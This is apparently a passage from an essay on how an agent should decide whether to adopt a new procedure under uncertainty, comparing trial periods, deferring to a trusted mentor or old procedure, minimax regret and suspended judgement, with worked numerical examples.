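This works only if the trial is harmless. If the harmful kind of situation carried a 1% chance of permanent damage worth 10,000 during those five days, the trial would be worth 36 − (0.8 × 0.01 × 10,000) = −44 at the same p. To know that a trial has no such risk, the judge needs some understanding of the situation, though often less than she would need to forecast the change's long-run value.

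The agent can also use the new procedure for familiar cases and keep the old one for the rest. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor choose whenever it explores. The mentor could be a person or an existing agent that people trust. Under their assumptions, Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it defers goes to zero. They add that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of acts only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. An old procedure can be valuable for the same reason. Letting it choose may then be safer than asking it to veto bad acts, because it may not recognise them.

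Whether a situation is unfamiliar depends on how similar we judge it to be to past ones. If the delivery program's new rule has worked in snow on quiet roads and in dry weather on busy ones, snow on a busy road could be classed as either familiar or unfamiliar. The old procedure might never have been used in those conditions either, in which case its age is no evidence that it will do well in them. The argument for deferring to the old procedure is much stronger where it has a record in such conditions or its designers understand how it works.

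Minimax regret, which Verbeek's three-lottery example used, needs no probabilities. If the agent makes the change, its largest possible regret is 1, because it would have been better off by 1 without it in the harmful situation. If it doesn't, its largest possible regret is 2. The rule therefore favours making the change, even if the harmful situation is 99% likely and the change has an expected loss of 0.97. As with the lotteries, adding or removing an option that the agent doesn't take can also change which option the rule selects. Minimax regret is most defensible when the agent knows nothing about the probabilities and the list of options isn't arbitrary, which is seldom true of possible rewrites.

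Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgement when no principle settles a belief or decision. For an agent whose p ranges from 20% to 50%, making the change permanently is neither better nor worse than refusing it, so the agent may do either or use another consideration to decide. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that this ignores information. An agent whose p ranges from 32% to 90% expects a gain somewhere between −0.04 and 1.7, and the rule treats this as no more favourable than a range from −0.4 to 0.5. If the edges of the range are vague, as Clifton and DiGiovanni accept, it seems odd that the verdict should depend so heavily on whether the lower edge is just below or just above one third.

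Suspended judgement about two acts also doesn't imply suspended judgement about every plan. A commenter described a donor who can't tell whether a cause does good or harm, but will soon learn something that counts for or against it. She can plan to give more if the news is good and less if it is bad, while keeping the expected amount the same. That looks better than giving a fixed amount, even though she remains unsure whether giving helps. The five-day trial is a clearer case. Across the agent's range for p, the trial is worth between 36 and 97.5, the permanent change is worth between −40 and 50, and refusing is worth 0. The trial is the best of the three at every probability in that range. One of the authors replied to the commenter that gathering information has side effects, so a plan to investigate may not be comparable with a plan to do something else. The same could be true of a trial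 if using the new procedure for five days affects other people in ways that nobody can assess.
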